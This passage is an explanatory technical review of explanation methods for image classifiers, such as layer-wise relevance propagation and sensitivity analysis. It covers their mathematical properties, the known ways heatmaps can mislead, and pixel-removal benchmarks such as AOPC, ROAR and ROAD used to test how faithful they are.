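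On the real networks, HiLRP's pixel scores add up to only 13% to 77% of the class score, mainly because of the gamma rule in the first layers, though its rules conserve relevance between patches almost exactly in a numerical reference version. A map that accounts for 13% of the class score is a poor decomposition of it, even if its ranking of the pixels is useful.

HiLRP does not cover MobileViT-v2. One of that model's layers normalises over the whole image, which makes every location depend on every other, and Nishankar and colleagues could not find a satisfactory rule for it. They tried treating the image-wide mean as a constant, by analogy with layer normalisation, but this worsened localisation and did not improve conservation. State-space models, which pass information from patch to patch by a recurrence instead of attention, would need a fifth rule that HiLRP does not yet include. A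 rule exists for deformable attention, in which the network learns which parts of the image to sample, but they have not yet tried it on a trained network.

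## What can be proved about the scores

Sensitivity analysis and LRP use explicit formulas, so researchers can prove properties of their scores that hold for every network of a given kind, even untested ones. These proofs apply only when their assumptions hold, and a real classifier may not meet them.

### The basic rule and gradient times input

In the small three-input network, the derivatives were 1, 3 and 6 and the inputs were 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 2, 3 and 0, the same relevances as the basic LRP rule. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) proves that the two methods agree in any network of linear, ReLU and max-pooling neurons, except at inputs where a neuron is exactly at a switching point.

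The proof works down from the output. Suppose the relevance of every neuron $j$ in some layer is its activation times the derivative of the class score with respect to that activation. This is true of the output neuron, where the derivative is 1. A ReLU that is on has $a_j = z_j$, so the division in the basic rule cancels:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j} = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{on}} w_{ij} \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j} = a_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}$$

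A ReLU that outputs zero has no relevance and passes no derivative down, and max pooling sends the relevance and the derivative to the same neuron. The statement therefore holds one layer lower, and repeating the argument extends it down to the pixels.

Biases don't disturb this equality as long as $z_j$ includes them, but they do change what the pixel scores add up to. If we treat each bias as one more input, the full account is

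$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial S}{\partial b_j} = S$$

The pixels receive the whole class score only if the network has no biases. In VGG-16, a very common network, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the biases received 92% of the score on average over 200 photographs, so a basic-rule heatmap of this network accounts for about 8% of the score.

The result means that the basic rule is not really an alternative to derivatives, and that it is also affected by the noise of shattered gradients. The result does not establish whether either map is faithful.

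Sarpong and Commey list the equality for the epsilon rule on ReLU networks without biases, but it is exact there only as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero. The equality fails for other activation functions. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network that uses a smooth function called GELU instead of ReLU, Gibaru and Nyiri measured a rank correlation of only 0.12 between the basic rule and gradient times input.

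### How the z-plus rule loses the upper layers

Passing relevance down one layer amounts to multiplying a list of relevances by a matrix $Z$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the fraction of neuron $j$'s relevance that goes to neuron $i$. The whole backward pass is then a product of matrices:

$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n R^{(n)}$$

Under the z-plus rule, the matrices have no negative entries. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) proves that a product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix as the number of factors grows. All the columns of a rank-1 matrix are multiples of a single vector $c$, so multiplying the matrix by any list of relevances also gives a multiple of $c$. Software rescales a heatmap before displaying it, so the picture would be the same whatever the upper layers contributed, except that its sign might flip.

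An example with two neurons per layer shows why. Suppose each neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the one directly below and 30% to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, the split is 70–30 after one layer, 58–42 after two and 50.5–49.5 after five. Starting at the second neuron reverses these splits, so after five layers it's hard to tell where the relevance came from. In general, each new column is a mixture of the old columns with no negative weights, so its direction lies between theirs, and the spread of directions narrows.

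The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Orthogonal columns send relevance to entirely different neurons. Filters of 1 by 1 pixel violate the second condition because they never mix locations, so the convergence happens only within each location. The theorem also concerns infinitely many layers and doesn't establish how far a network with 16 or 50 layers has converged.

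Sixt and colleagues therefore measured it. They replaced the relevances at an upper layer with random numbers, did this twice, and passed both lists down. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two results $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction, so the random starting values made no difference. On 200 ImageNet images, with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly every method with a modified backward pass reached at least 0.99. These included guided backpropagation, deconvolution, and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which the theorem doesn't cover because it allows negative entries. In a network of only six layers, the median for z-plus was above 0.999999. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier.

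In practice, the heatmap therefore barely depends on the class. Sixt and colleagues computed z-plus maps of one picture for "Persian cat" and for "King Charles spaniel", and the two were practically identical. Gibaru and Nyiri compared the maps for the two highest-scoring classes on 50 photographs with VGG-16, and found that the rank correlation of the pixels was 1.00 for z-plus and 0.76 for the basic rule. A map that is nearly the same for two classes can't show why the network chose one over the other. The result is also a problem for deep Taylor decomposition, because the best-justified LRP rule is among the fastest to converge.

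The basic rule and DeepLIFT were the exceptions. The basic rule is gradient times input, and its matrices contain both positive and negative entries. DeepLIFT, a later method by Shrikumar and colleagues, divides up the difference in score between the image and a reference image. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but at each linear layer, negative relevance that passes through a negative weight is added to the positive relevance. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too.

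Defenders of LRP reply that practitioners use composites, which apply the basic or epsilon rule in the upper layers. Sixt and colleagues tested composites that apply the basic rule to the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, changing the upper layers made whole regions of the maps stronger or weaker but left the fine detail the same. On ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer, the composite didn't solve the problem.

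I think the reply is about half right. The class controls the strength of whole regions, which may be enough to show whether a network relies on the boat or the water. But the fine lines in such a map come from the lower layers and would look much the same for another class, so they are poor evidence that the classifier uses the boat's outline. Sixt and colleagues also note that these heatmaps mostly highlight contours, although other experiments suggest that convolutional networks respond more to texture than to shape. They did not test the gamma rule. The theorem doesn't cover this rule because it allows negative entries, although it comes close to z-plus when $\gamma$ is large.

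### Shifting every pixel value

Pixel values can run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0, and a network can be adjusted so that the choice makes no difference to its predictions. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used this to compare heatmaps of two networks that do the same thing. If $m$ is the shift added to every input, changing the biases of the first layer to

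$$b_j' = b_j - \sum_i w_{ij} m_i$$

cancels it exactly. All activations, all predictions and all derivatives stay the same.

Sensitivity maps therefore don't change, but basic LRP maps do. For example, the earlier neuron has weights of 0.5 and −3, a bias of 1 and inputs of 2 and 0. Its output is 2, and the basic rule assigns 1 to the first input, 0 to the second and 1 to the bias. If we add 1 to both inputs and change the bias to 3.5, the output is still 2, but the rule now assigns 1.5 to the first input and −3 to the second. The second input, which had looked irrelevant, now looks like strong evidence against the neuron's activation.

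Kindermans and colleagues did this with a three-layer network trained on MNIST. Gradient times input, LRP, and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gave different maps after the shift. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave the same maps, because that baseline shifts with the data. They then used a checkerboard pattern as the shift, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps of all these methods, including Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

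The experiment shows that the basic rule implicitly compares each input with zero, which represents black in one network and white in the other. Neither map is wrong, but a reader can't interpret either without knowing which color zero represents.

This is mainly a problem for the layer that receives the pixels, since zero has a natural meaning further up, where it marks a ReLU that is off. The $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule avoids it. If the lowest and highest allowed values shift along with the pixel, its numerator becomes

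$$(x_i + m_i) w_{ij} - (l_i + m_i) w_{ij}^+ - (u_i + m_i) w_{ij}^- = x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - u_i w_{ij}^-$$

because $w_{ij} = w_{ij}^+ + w_{ij}^-$. A composite with this rule in the first layer gives the same heatmap before and after the shift.

### Changing the scores but not the probabilities

Sensitivity analysis passes that test but is open to another change that leaves the predictions alone. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ of the image to every class score. The softmax ignores it:

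$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so scores of 5 and 3 give the same probabilities as 105 and 103. Adding the same function $g$ of the image to every class score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it adds the derivatives of $g$ to the derivatives of each score. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, two classifiers with identical probabilities on every image can have completely different sensitivity maps for their class scores.

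*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's class scores tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever the class, while heatmaps computed from its probabilities didn't change. The paper says the weakness extends to LRP, which makes sense because LRP starts from the class score, which now includes $g$.

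One remedy is to explain the probability instead, as *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) recommends. This brings back the objection of Simonyan and colleagues, that a probability can rise merely because other classes lose support. The derivative of its logarithm shows the trade-off:

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}$$

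The function $g$ cancels in the predicted probabilities because they add up to one, and it also cancels in the difference between two class scores. Both quantities compare classes, so the predicted probabilities can support an answer to "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" but not to "Why husky?"

Ordinary training has no step designed to add such a function, so the result doesn't show that the derivatives of a normally trained network mislead. But it does raise the question of why those derivatives look sensible at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the class scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. In their experiments, mainly on a 100-class version of CIFAR, gradient maps became more structured and more explanatory when training brought this implicit model closer to the real images, and worse when training did the opposite. If they are right, a tidy gradient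 map may partly show what a typical boat looks like rather than what the network uses to tell boats from other things.

### Small changes to the image

Heatmaps can also differ when the network stays the same and only the image changes. Srinivas and Fleuret cite Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), among others, for the finding that nearly identical images can have arbitrarily different heatmaps. Sarpong and Commey say it is well documented that such small changes to the image can have a negligible effect on the prediction.

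The explanation lies in the curvature of the class score. For a smooth function and a small change $d$ to the image,

$$S(x + d) \approx S(x) + \nabla S \cdot d, \qquad \nabla S(x + d) \approx \nabla S(x) + H d$$

where $\nabla S$ is the list of derivatives and $H$ contains the second derivatives, which measure curvature. The first quantity can stay nearly constant while the second changes a lot. For example, let $S = x_1 + 50x_2^2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The derivatives are 1 and 0, so only $x_1$ seems to matter. Raising $x_2$ to 0.02 changes the score from 1 to 1.02, but the derivatives are now 1 and 2, and $x_2$ ranks first.

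A ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, so its derivatives jump at the edges. Many edges close together have much the same effect as strong curvature. If the curvature is at most $K$, the derivatives can change by at most $K$ times the size of the change to the image. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function rounds off the edges and lowers this limit, but the network being explained is then slightly different.

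The basic LRP rule has the same weakness, and Gibaru and Nyiri show why. If a neuron receives contributions of 5 and −5, it is just off and has no relevance. If the first contribution rises to 5.01, the neuron switches on with an activation of 0.01. With a derivative of 1, its relevance is only 0.01, but the basic rule splits this into 5.01 and −5. The z-plus rule would pass on only 0.01. When Gibaru and Nyiri added barely measurable random noise to 40 photographs, the basic map of VGG-16 changed by 1.5% and the z-plus map by 0.06%. Under any rule, the map can still jump when a max-pooling layer selects a different neuron.

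Random noise is much milder than a change chosen to alter the map, so these numbers are weak evidence about the worst case. A map can also be stable without being faithful, for example because it hardly depends on the upper layers. The sensitivity maps before and after a change are each correct about the derivatives at their own image, even when they differ.

### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how the model's output would respond if one pixel changed by up to $\delta$. Their result concerns methods that are complete and linear relative to a baseline, which may be one image or a collection. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the model's output minus the model's average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions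 of each pixel, a pixel's score depends only on that pixel's function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others.

The user looks at the pixel's score and decides between two possible behaviours, such as "brightening raises the output" and "brightening lowers it". Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, both taken for the worst model. For every complete and linear method,

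$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin flip also reaches 1.

Two models that take a single pixel as input show why. The pixel has the value 0.5 and the baseline is 0. In model A, the output equals the pixel value. In model B, the output rises from 0 to 0.6 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.4, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 0.5 at the actual pixel value. Completeness requires a score of 0.5 in both cases, although brightening the pixel raises the output of A and lowers that of B. The proof generalises this example: whatever the model's behaviour near the image, changing the function farther away can produce any desired score. The proof requires that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the family of possible models includes functions changed in this way. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the second condition.

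The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is about what we can learn from complete and linear attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey summarise it too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain derivative always gives the correct answer if the change is small enough.

The theorem describes a worst case, which may not be typical, so the researchers also trained ten networks on each of three small image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, and varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing, but so did derivatives and SmoothGrad, which the theorem doesn't cover. The experiment tested individual pixels, whereas most people read a heatmap by regions, so I would not conclude that heatmaps can't distinguish a boat from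 water.

Their alternative is to query the model directly. If a watermark covers ten pixels and the model's output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations would detect, without false alarms, more than 90% of cases where a 5% change in those pixels moves the output by over 1%.

The theorem as stated does not apply to LRP. The basic rule is gradient times input, so it is linear in the required sense, but it isn't complete when the network has biases. It would give 0.5 for model A and −0.5 for model B, which distinguishes them. Without biases, the rule is complete relative to a zero baseline, but the network's output is then proportional to the brightness of the whole image, so it cannot produce the bend in model B. The z-plus and alpha-beta rules depend on the weights and not just on the function the network computes, so they don't meet the definition of a method.

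LRP still has the same underlying problem. In a network with a single input, any rule that conserves relevance exactly must give that input the whole score, which is 0.5 for both models. The more strictly an implementation conserves relevance, for instance by spreading the biases' share over the pixels, the closer it comes to the methods in the theorem.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a later paper with a similar name, addresses a different question. It gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on the existence of equally good models that use the features differently. For example, boats and water are strongly correlated, so one network might use the boat while an equally accurate one uses the water. This limits what a heatmap can show about boats in general, but it doesn't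 prevent us from explaining one particular network.

### One derivation for several LRP rules

Gibaru and Nyiri's main result, from November 2026, is that several LRP rules solve the same optimisation problem. They treat relevance as a flow along the network's connections, with conservation as a constraint. Many flows satisfy this constraint, so they choose the one whose proportions at each neuron are closest to those of a reference flow $\rho$, which assigns a number to each connection. They measure closeness by relative entropy, which is zero only when the proportions match.

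The solution is unique. The relevance that neuron $j$ sends to neuron $i$ is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\rho_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} \rho_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

provided the sum isn't zero. If the reference consists of the contributions $z_{ij}$, this is the basic rule. If it consists of their positive parts, it is z-plus, and a weighted combination of the positive and negative parts gives the alpha-beta rule. The derivation also settles what the alpha-beta rule should do at a neuron with only positive contributions, where the usual formula fails to conserve relevance: the optimal flow follows z-plus there.

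However, the optimisation takes the reference as given. For any usable reference, a permitted flow can match its proportions exactly, so the minimum is always zero and no reference scores better than another. The basic rule and z-plus rank the inputs of the small network differently, yet each reaches this minimum for its own reference. A reference that assigns 1 to every active connection would also be usable, even though it would ignore the size of the weights and spread each neuron's relevance evenly over its active inputs. Gibaru and Nyiri state that their theorem does not select a reference or guarantee faithfulness.

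The rule also depends on how closeness is measured. Comparing the amounts on each connection, instead of the proportions at each neuron, leads to a new rule called Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation. Its result can depend on how the network's internal activations are scaled. In one example, it assigns a hidden neuron 3.33 of a class score of 5. Multiplying the neuron's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the network's function unchanged, but the rule now assigns the neuron 4.29.

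On VGG-16, all of these rules conserved the class score, up to rounding error, when the share assigned to the biases was included. That share was 16% under z-plus and 9% under the Sinkhorn rule, far less than under the basic rule.

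## Tests that remove pixels and watch the prediction

A proof about a heatmap formula doesn't establish that the top-scoring pixels matter to a particular trained network, so the usual test is to remove those pixels and run the network again. If the heatmap is faithful, removing the highest-scoring pixels first should make the class score fall quickly. Bach and colleagues tried this in 2015 on images with only two pixel values, by flipping pixels from one value to the other. Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs the same year.

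### Removal curves

A removal curve plots the class score as pixels disappear in the order the heatmap gives. To compare curves, Samek and colleagues compute the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. If $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image and $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, the AOPC for one image is

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(S(x^{(0)}) - S(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in the model's score as pixels are removed, counting the initial drop of zero, and is then averaged over many images. For example, suppose the score for one image starts at 10 and three removals take it to 6, 3 and 1. The drops are 0, 4, 7 and 9, so the AOPC is 20/4 = 5. If another heatmap of the same image produces scores of 10, 9, 7 and 4, its AOPC is 2.5. The first heatmap does better because its early removals lower the score more.

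Only the ranking of the pixels affects the result, so doubling every score in a heatmap or adding a constant to each one changes nothing. Removal curves therefore don't test conservation, and an LRP heatmap that accounts for 13% of the class score could still come first.

Many papers report two measures, the deletion score and the insertion score. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) defines the deletion score as the average probability of the class as pixels are removed, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average probability as the same pixels are added to a blank image in the same order, so higher is better.

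The AOPC equals the starting score minus the average height of the removal curve, so it measures much the same thing as the deletion score. The insertion score is equivalent to removing the least important pixels first, because an image that shows only the top 30% of its pixels is missing the bottom 70%.

### The 2015 comparison

Samek and colleagues compared LRP, deconvolution and sensitivity analysis on 5,040 images from each of three collections: ImageNet, MIT Places and SUN397. They used two networks that other researchers had trained, one on ImageNet and one on MIT Places, and left them unchanged. The MIT Places network also classified the SUN397 images.

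For each image, they computed a heatmap for the predicted class and divided the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels. They then replaced the squares with random noise one at a time, starting with the square that had the highest heatmap score. Each square covers 0.157% of the image, so 100 steps replaced 15.7% of it. They repeated this ten times to average out the randomness, and also replaced squares in random order for comparison. They chose noise because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if arbitrary changes to it lowered the classifier's score for the predicted class.

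LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came second and did clearly better than random order, while sensitivity analysis came last. LRP's epsilon rule did slightly better than its alpha-beta rule. The methods beat random order by much more on ImageNet than on the two scene collections, where almost any square contains some evidence.

On SUN397, removing the squares that sensitivity analysis ranked highest did less damage than removing squares at random. On MIT Places, with the same network, sensitivity analysis did better than random order, at least at first.

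Samek and colleagues attribute this to the network having been trained on MIT Places. The SUN397 images lay outside the range in which training had shaped the class score properly, so the derivatives there were less meaningful. They argue that LRP and deconvolution depend less on the score's local behaviour, which is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They also note that a derivative describes a small change in one direction, whereas the test makes large changes in arbitrary directions. The test therefore partly measures something that sensitivity analysis isn't designed to compute.

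They also compared the heatmaps' file sizes, reasoning that a good heatmap highlights the relevant regions and little else, so it should compress well. On ImageNet, PNG files averaged 177 kilobytes for sensitivity analysis, 164 for deconvolution and 154 for LRP, while JPEG files averaged 22, 18 and 13 kilobytes. The order was the same on the other two collections. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a blank heatmap would compress best, and a network that uses many scattered details should have a complicated heatmap.

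All five researchers had also written the paper that introduced LRP. They defend the comparison by noting that they kept LRP's original settings and that the removal test doesn't depend on conservation. They also think the setup slightly disadvantaged LRP, because LRP treats a class score of zero as neutral and these networks don't. These points are reasonable, but the researchers still chose the replacement value, the size of the squares and the number of steps, and later experiments showed that such choices can reverse a ranking.

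The AOPC also depends on the network. When Samek and colleagues followed a network through its training on CIFAR-10, the AOPC of its heatmaps rose along with its accuracy. A higher AOPC on one network than on another therefore doesn't mean the heatmap method works better on the first network.

In a 2020 review, Samek and colleagues repeated the test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, filling the removed areas from the surrounding image instead of with noise. Removing pixels in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients made the score fall fastest at first, but the curve then levelled off. They attribute this to adversarial examples, in which a few well-chosen changes disrupt the prediction without removing much evidence of the object. LRP and occlusion didn't have this problem. A steep removal curve can therefore result from removing evidence of the object or from this adversarial effect.

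### Damaged images and retraining

A photograph with a hundred squares of noise in it is unlike anything in the training set. The score may fall because the noise covered evidence the network was using, or because the network handles strange images badly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images damaged in the same way still reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images had survived, but the original network couldn't use it.

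*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrates the same flaw by adding random masking to a removal test on VGG-16. It concludes that both the lost information and the isolated removed pixels lower the score, so the slope of a removal curve reflects both effects.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of unfamiliar holes in the image. Experimenters compute a heatmap for every training and test image, then replace the 10% of pixels with the highest heatmap scores with the image's average colour. They train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If the heatmaps are good, accuracy should fall quickly, because even a network that has learned to cope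 with the holes will lack the evidence.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 input numbers, of which only four carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the 12 useless inputs, 75% of the total, were gone and informative ones began to be removed.

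They then tested 18 ways of computing heatmaps on ImageNet and two collections of food and bird photographs, training five networks for every setting. Plain gradient maps, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than ranking pixels at random. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better. The first squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the second takes their variance. The experiment didn't include LRP.

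These poor results don't establish that gradient maps are unfaithful, because ROAR trains a new network instead of testing the one that the heatmaps explain. Suppose a classifier recognises boats only by the hull and sail, and a faithful heatmap marks them. Once ROAR removes those pixels, a new network can learn to recognise boats by the water and remain accurate, so ROAR would give the faithful heatmap a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that inputs can be redundant, so they measure accuracy at several levels of removal, but this helps only once the water is removed too. ROAR measures where a dataset contains information about the labels, and a particular network may not use all of it.

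*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR also persistently favours blurry heatmaps. Redundancy between neighbouring pixels is a likely reason. A speckled map removes scattered pixels, whose values a network can largely infer from their neighbours, while a blurry map removes whole regions. This bias might partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad do well on ROAR and plain gradient maps do poorly.

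### Information in the shape of the hole

The holes left by removing pixels can reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A faithful heatmap marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole where the object was. A network retrained on these images can get the answer from the hole's position, so its accuracy won't fall.

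They analyse this with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the image after the holes have a replacement value. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\,|\,M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\,|\,x')$$

The left side is the information the damaged image contains about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which the test should measure. The second term is the information the mask alone contains about the class. The last term is the information the mask would add once the damaged image is known.

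In the left-or-right example with equally common classes, the mask provides one bit, which is enough to identify the class, and the remaining pixels add nothing. If the holes are plain grey, the mask is visible, so the last term is zero and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A network could then achieve perfect accuracy even though the object is gone. If the filling hid the holes completely, the last term would be one bit and the total would be zero, which is the correct result for this heatmap.

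Rong and colleagues therefore fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the hole harder to detect. They found that retraining then made little difference. In two comparisons, the rankings of heatmap methods with and without retraining had rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.94. Their test, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), skips retraining, so it uses up to 99% less computation and tests the same network that the heatmaps explain.

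The rankings also depended much less on whether the test removed the most or the least important pixels first. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds that ROAD is biased toward blurry maps too, so two tests can agree because they share a bias.

### Removing one patch at a time

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divide each image into 16 patches. To prepare an existing network for missing patches, they continue training it with one randomly chosen patch blanked out in half of the images. In the test, they blank out each patch in turn and record how far the class score falls. They compute the rank correlation between these drops and the heatmap's total score in each patch. A correlation of 1 means that the heatmap ranks the patches in the same order as the drops, and random scores would average 0.

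The network has been trained on images with one missing patch, so such images are no longer outside its training distribution. The choice of patch in training doesn't depend on the image, so its position can't reveal the label. The same adapted network can also test every heatmap method, whereas ROAR requires new networks for each.

The adapted network seems to differ only slightly from the original. Adapting ResNet-50 changed the probability of the correct class by 0.049 on average, while the average difference between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 was 0.133.

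The ranking differs considerably from the one that cumulative removal gives on the original ResNet-50:

| Method | Cumulative removal, original network | One patch at a time, adapted network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.124 | 0.070 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.196 | 0.127 |
| Integrated Gradients, constant baseline | 0.162 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients, noise baseline | 0.198 | 0.255 |
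| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.236 |

Higher is better in both columns, but the scales differ, so only the order of the methods is comparable. Grad-CAM leads by a wide margin in the first column and loses its lead in the second. The columns differ in other ways besides the adaptation, but Grad-CAM also led when Hesse and colleagues tested the original network on images with single patches removed. Its lead on the original network seems to depend partly on how a network that hasn't been adapted to missing patches reacts to them.

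The replacement value made little difference in this test. Rankings using a constant colour had a rank correlation of 0.99 with those using random noise and 0.96 with those using blur. However, the adapted networks had been trained with whichever replacement the test used, so the choice may still matter for a network without that training.

Even the best score in the table, 0.255, is low, though high scores are possible on this test. BagNet, a network that evaluates small patches of the image separately and adds up the evidence, scored 0.797 with the heatmap it produces itself. But BagNet is less accurate, at 68% on ImageNet compared with 77% for the adapted ResNet-50.

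The ResNet-50 comparison doesn't list LRP. However, ResNet-50 is a ReLU network, so the basic LRP rule gives the same heatmap as gradient times input and would also score about 0.07, below sensitivity analysis. On a vision transformer, Hesse and colleagues tested a version of LRP designed for attention layers, and it tied for first with Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline. All methods did worse on the transformer than on ResNet-50.

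The test can miss evidence that appears in several places. If a boat fills two patches and either is enough to recognise it, removing one will barely change the score, and both will look unimportant. Removing patches separately can also overstate their total effect, as it did in the small worked network. Hesse and colleagues accept this as a simplification. The test also can't check anything smaller than a patch. When the researchers used 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

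### Rankings that depend on the replacement value

Without adaptation, which method ranks first can depend on the replacement value. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) ran the same comparison in 40 setups, combining five replacement values, four region sizes and two versions of ResNet-50, with 100 ImageNet images. The setups produced 17 different rankings of the methods when the most important regions were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first.

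Here are four of their results, from best to worst. The removed pixels are replaced with either a piece of another training image or content generated by a diffusion model, a network that can fill a hole in an image realistically.

| | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| Piece of another image | Integrated Gradients, LRP, sensitivity analysis | LRP, sensitivity analysis, Integrated Gradients |
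| Diffusion model | LRP, sensitivity analysis, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, sensitivity analysis |

Integrated Gradients moves between first and last place depending on the setup, so a researcher could make it look excellent or terrible by choosing the setup. But LRP is ahead of sensitivity analysis in all four cases. The 2015 experiment compared the same two methods, and its result holds here when the replacement value or the removal order changes.

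Blücher and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how the network responds to random removal. Let $r$ be the average probability of the class when regions are removed in random order. If the replacement value disrupts the network's predictions, $r$ is low. A method can beat random order by at most $r$ when the most important regions are removed first, because probabilities can't fall below zero, and by at most $1 - r$ when the least important are removed first.

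With $r = 0.2$, for example, the first test has only 0.2 of room to separate good methods from bad ones, while the second has 0.8. The second test may still be unreliable, because a low $r$ means that the network is struggling with the damaged images. Their solution is to add the two improvements over random order. If $D$ is the deletion score and $I$ the insertion score,

$$(r - D) + (I - r) = I - D$$

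The random baseline cancels out in this combined score, which produced only seven different rankings over the 40 setups. The remaining disagreements involved neighbouring and low-ranked methods.

In their final comparison, where random order scores zero, LRP scored 0.35, sensitivity analysis 0.25, Integrated Gradients 0.23 and gradient times input 0.05. Smoothing raised sensitivity analysis to 0.30. This is the most useful recent removal result for LRP and sensitivity analysis, and LRP's lead is moderate. None of the three researchers wrote the original LRP papers, although two work at the Berlin institutions where LRP's developers worked.

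LRP scored 0.35 and gradient times input scored 0.05. The network was a ResNet-50, for which the basic LRP rule is the same as gradient times input, so the LRP version tested must have used other rules. Taking the absolute value of gradient times input raised its score to 0.19, which accounts for some of the difference. A removal result for "LRP" therefore applies only to the rules used in that experiment. The basic rule does badly both here and in the single-patch test.

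These scores come from dividing each image into just 25 regions. They support using an LRP heatmap to find which parts of an image matter, but they provide no evidence about the thin outlines inside those parts.

Realistic fillings don't settle what to put in the holes, because they can replace a removed object with a similar one. Blücher and colleagues found that diffusion fillings disturbed the networks least, and that a vision transformer responded to them much as it did when the patches were missing from its input altogether. But a diffusion model completes a picture from what remains. Given open water around a boat-shaped hole, it might generate another boat, and the score would stay high even though the classifier had used the original boat.

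People also can't tell by looking which images will be unusual for a network. One of the two versions of ResNet-50 still predicted the correct class confidently when plain squares covered much of the picture. Blücher and colleagues attribute this to its training on heavily altered images, which taught it to ignore blank areas.

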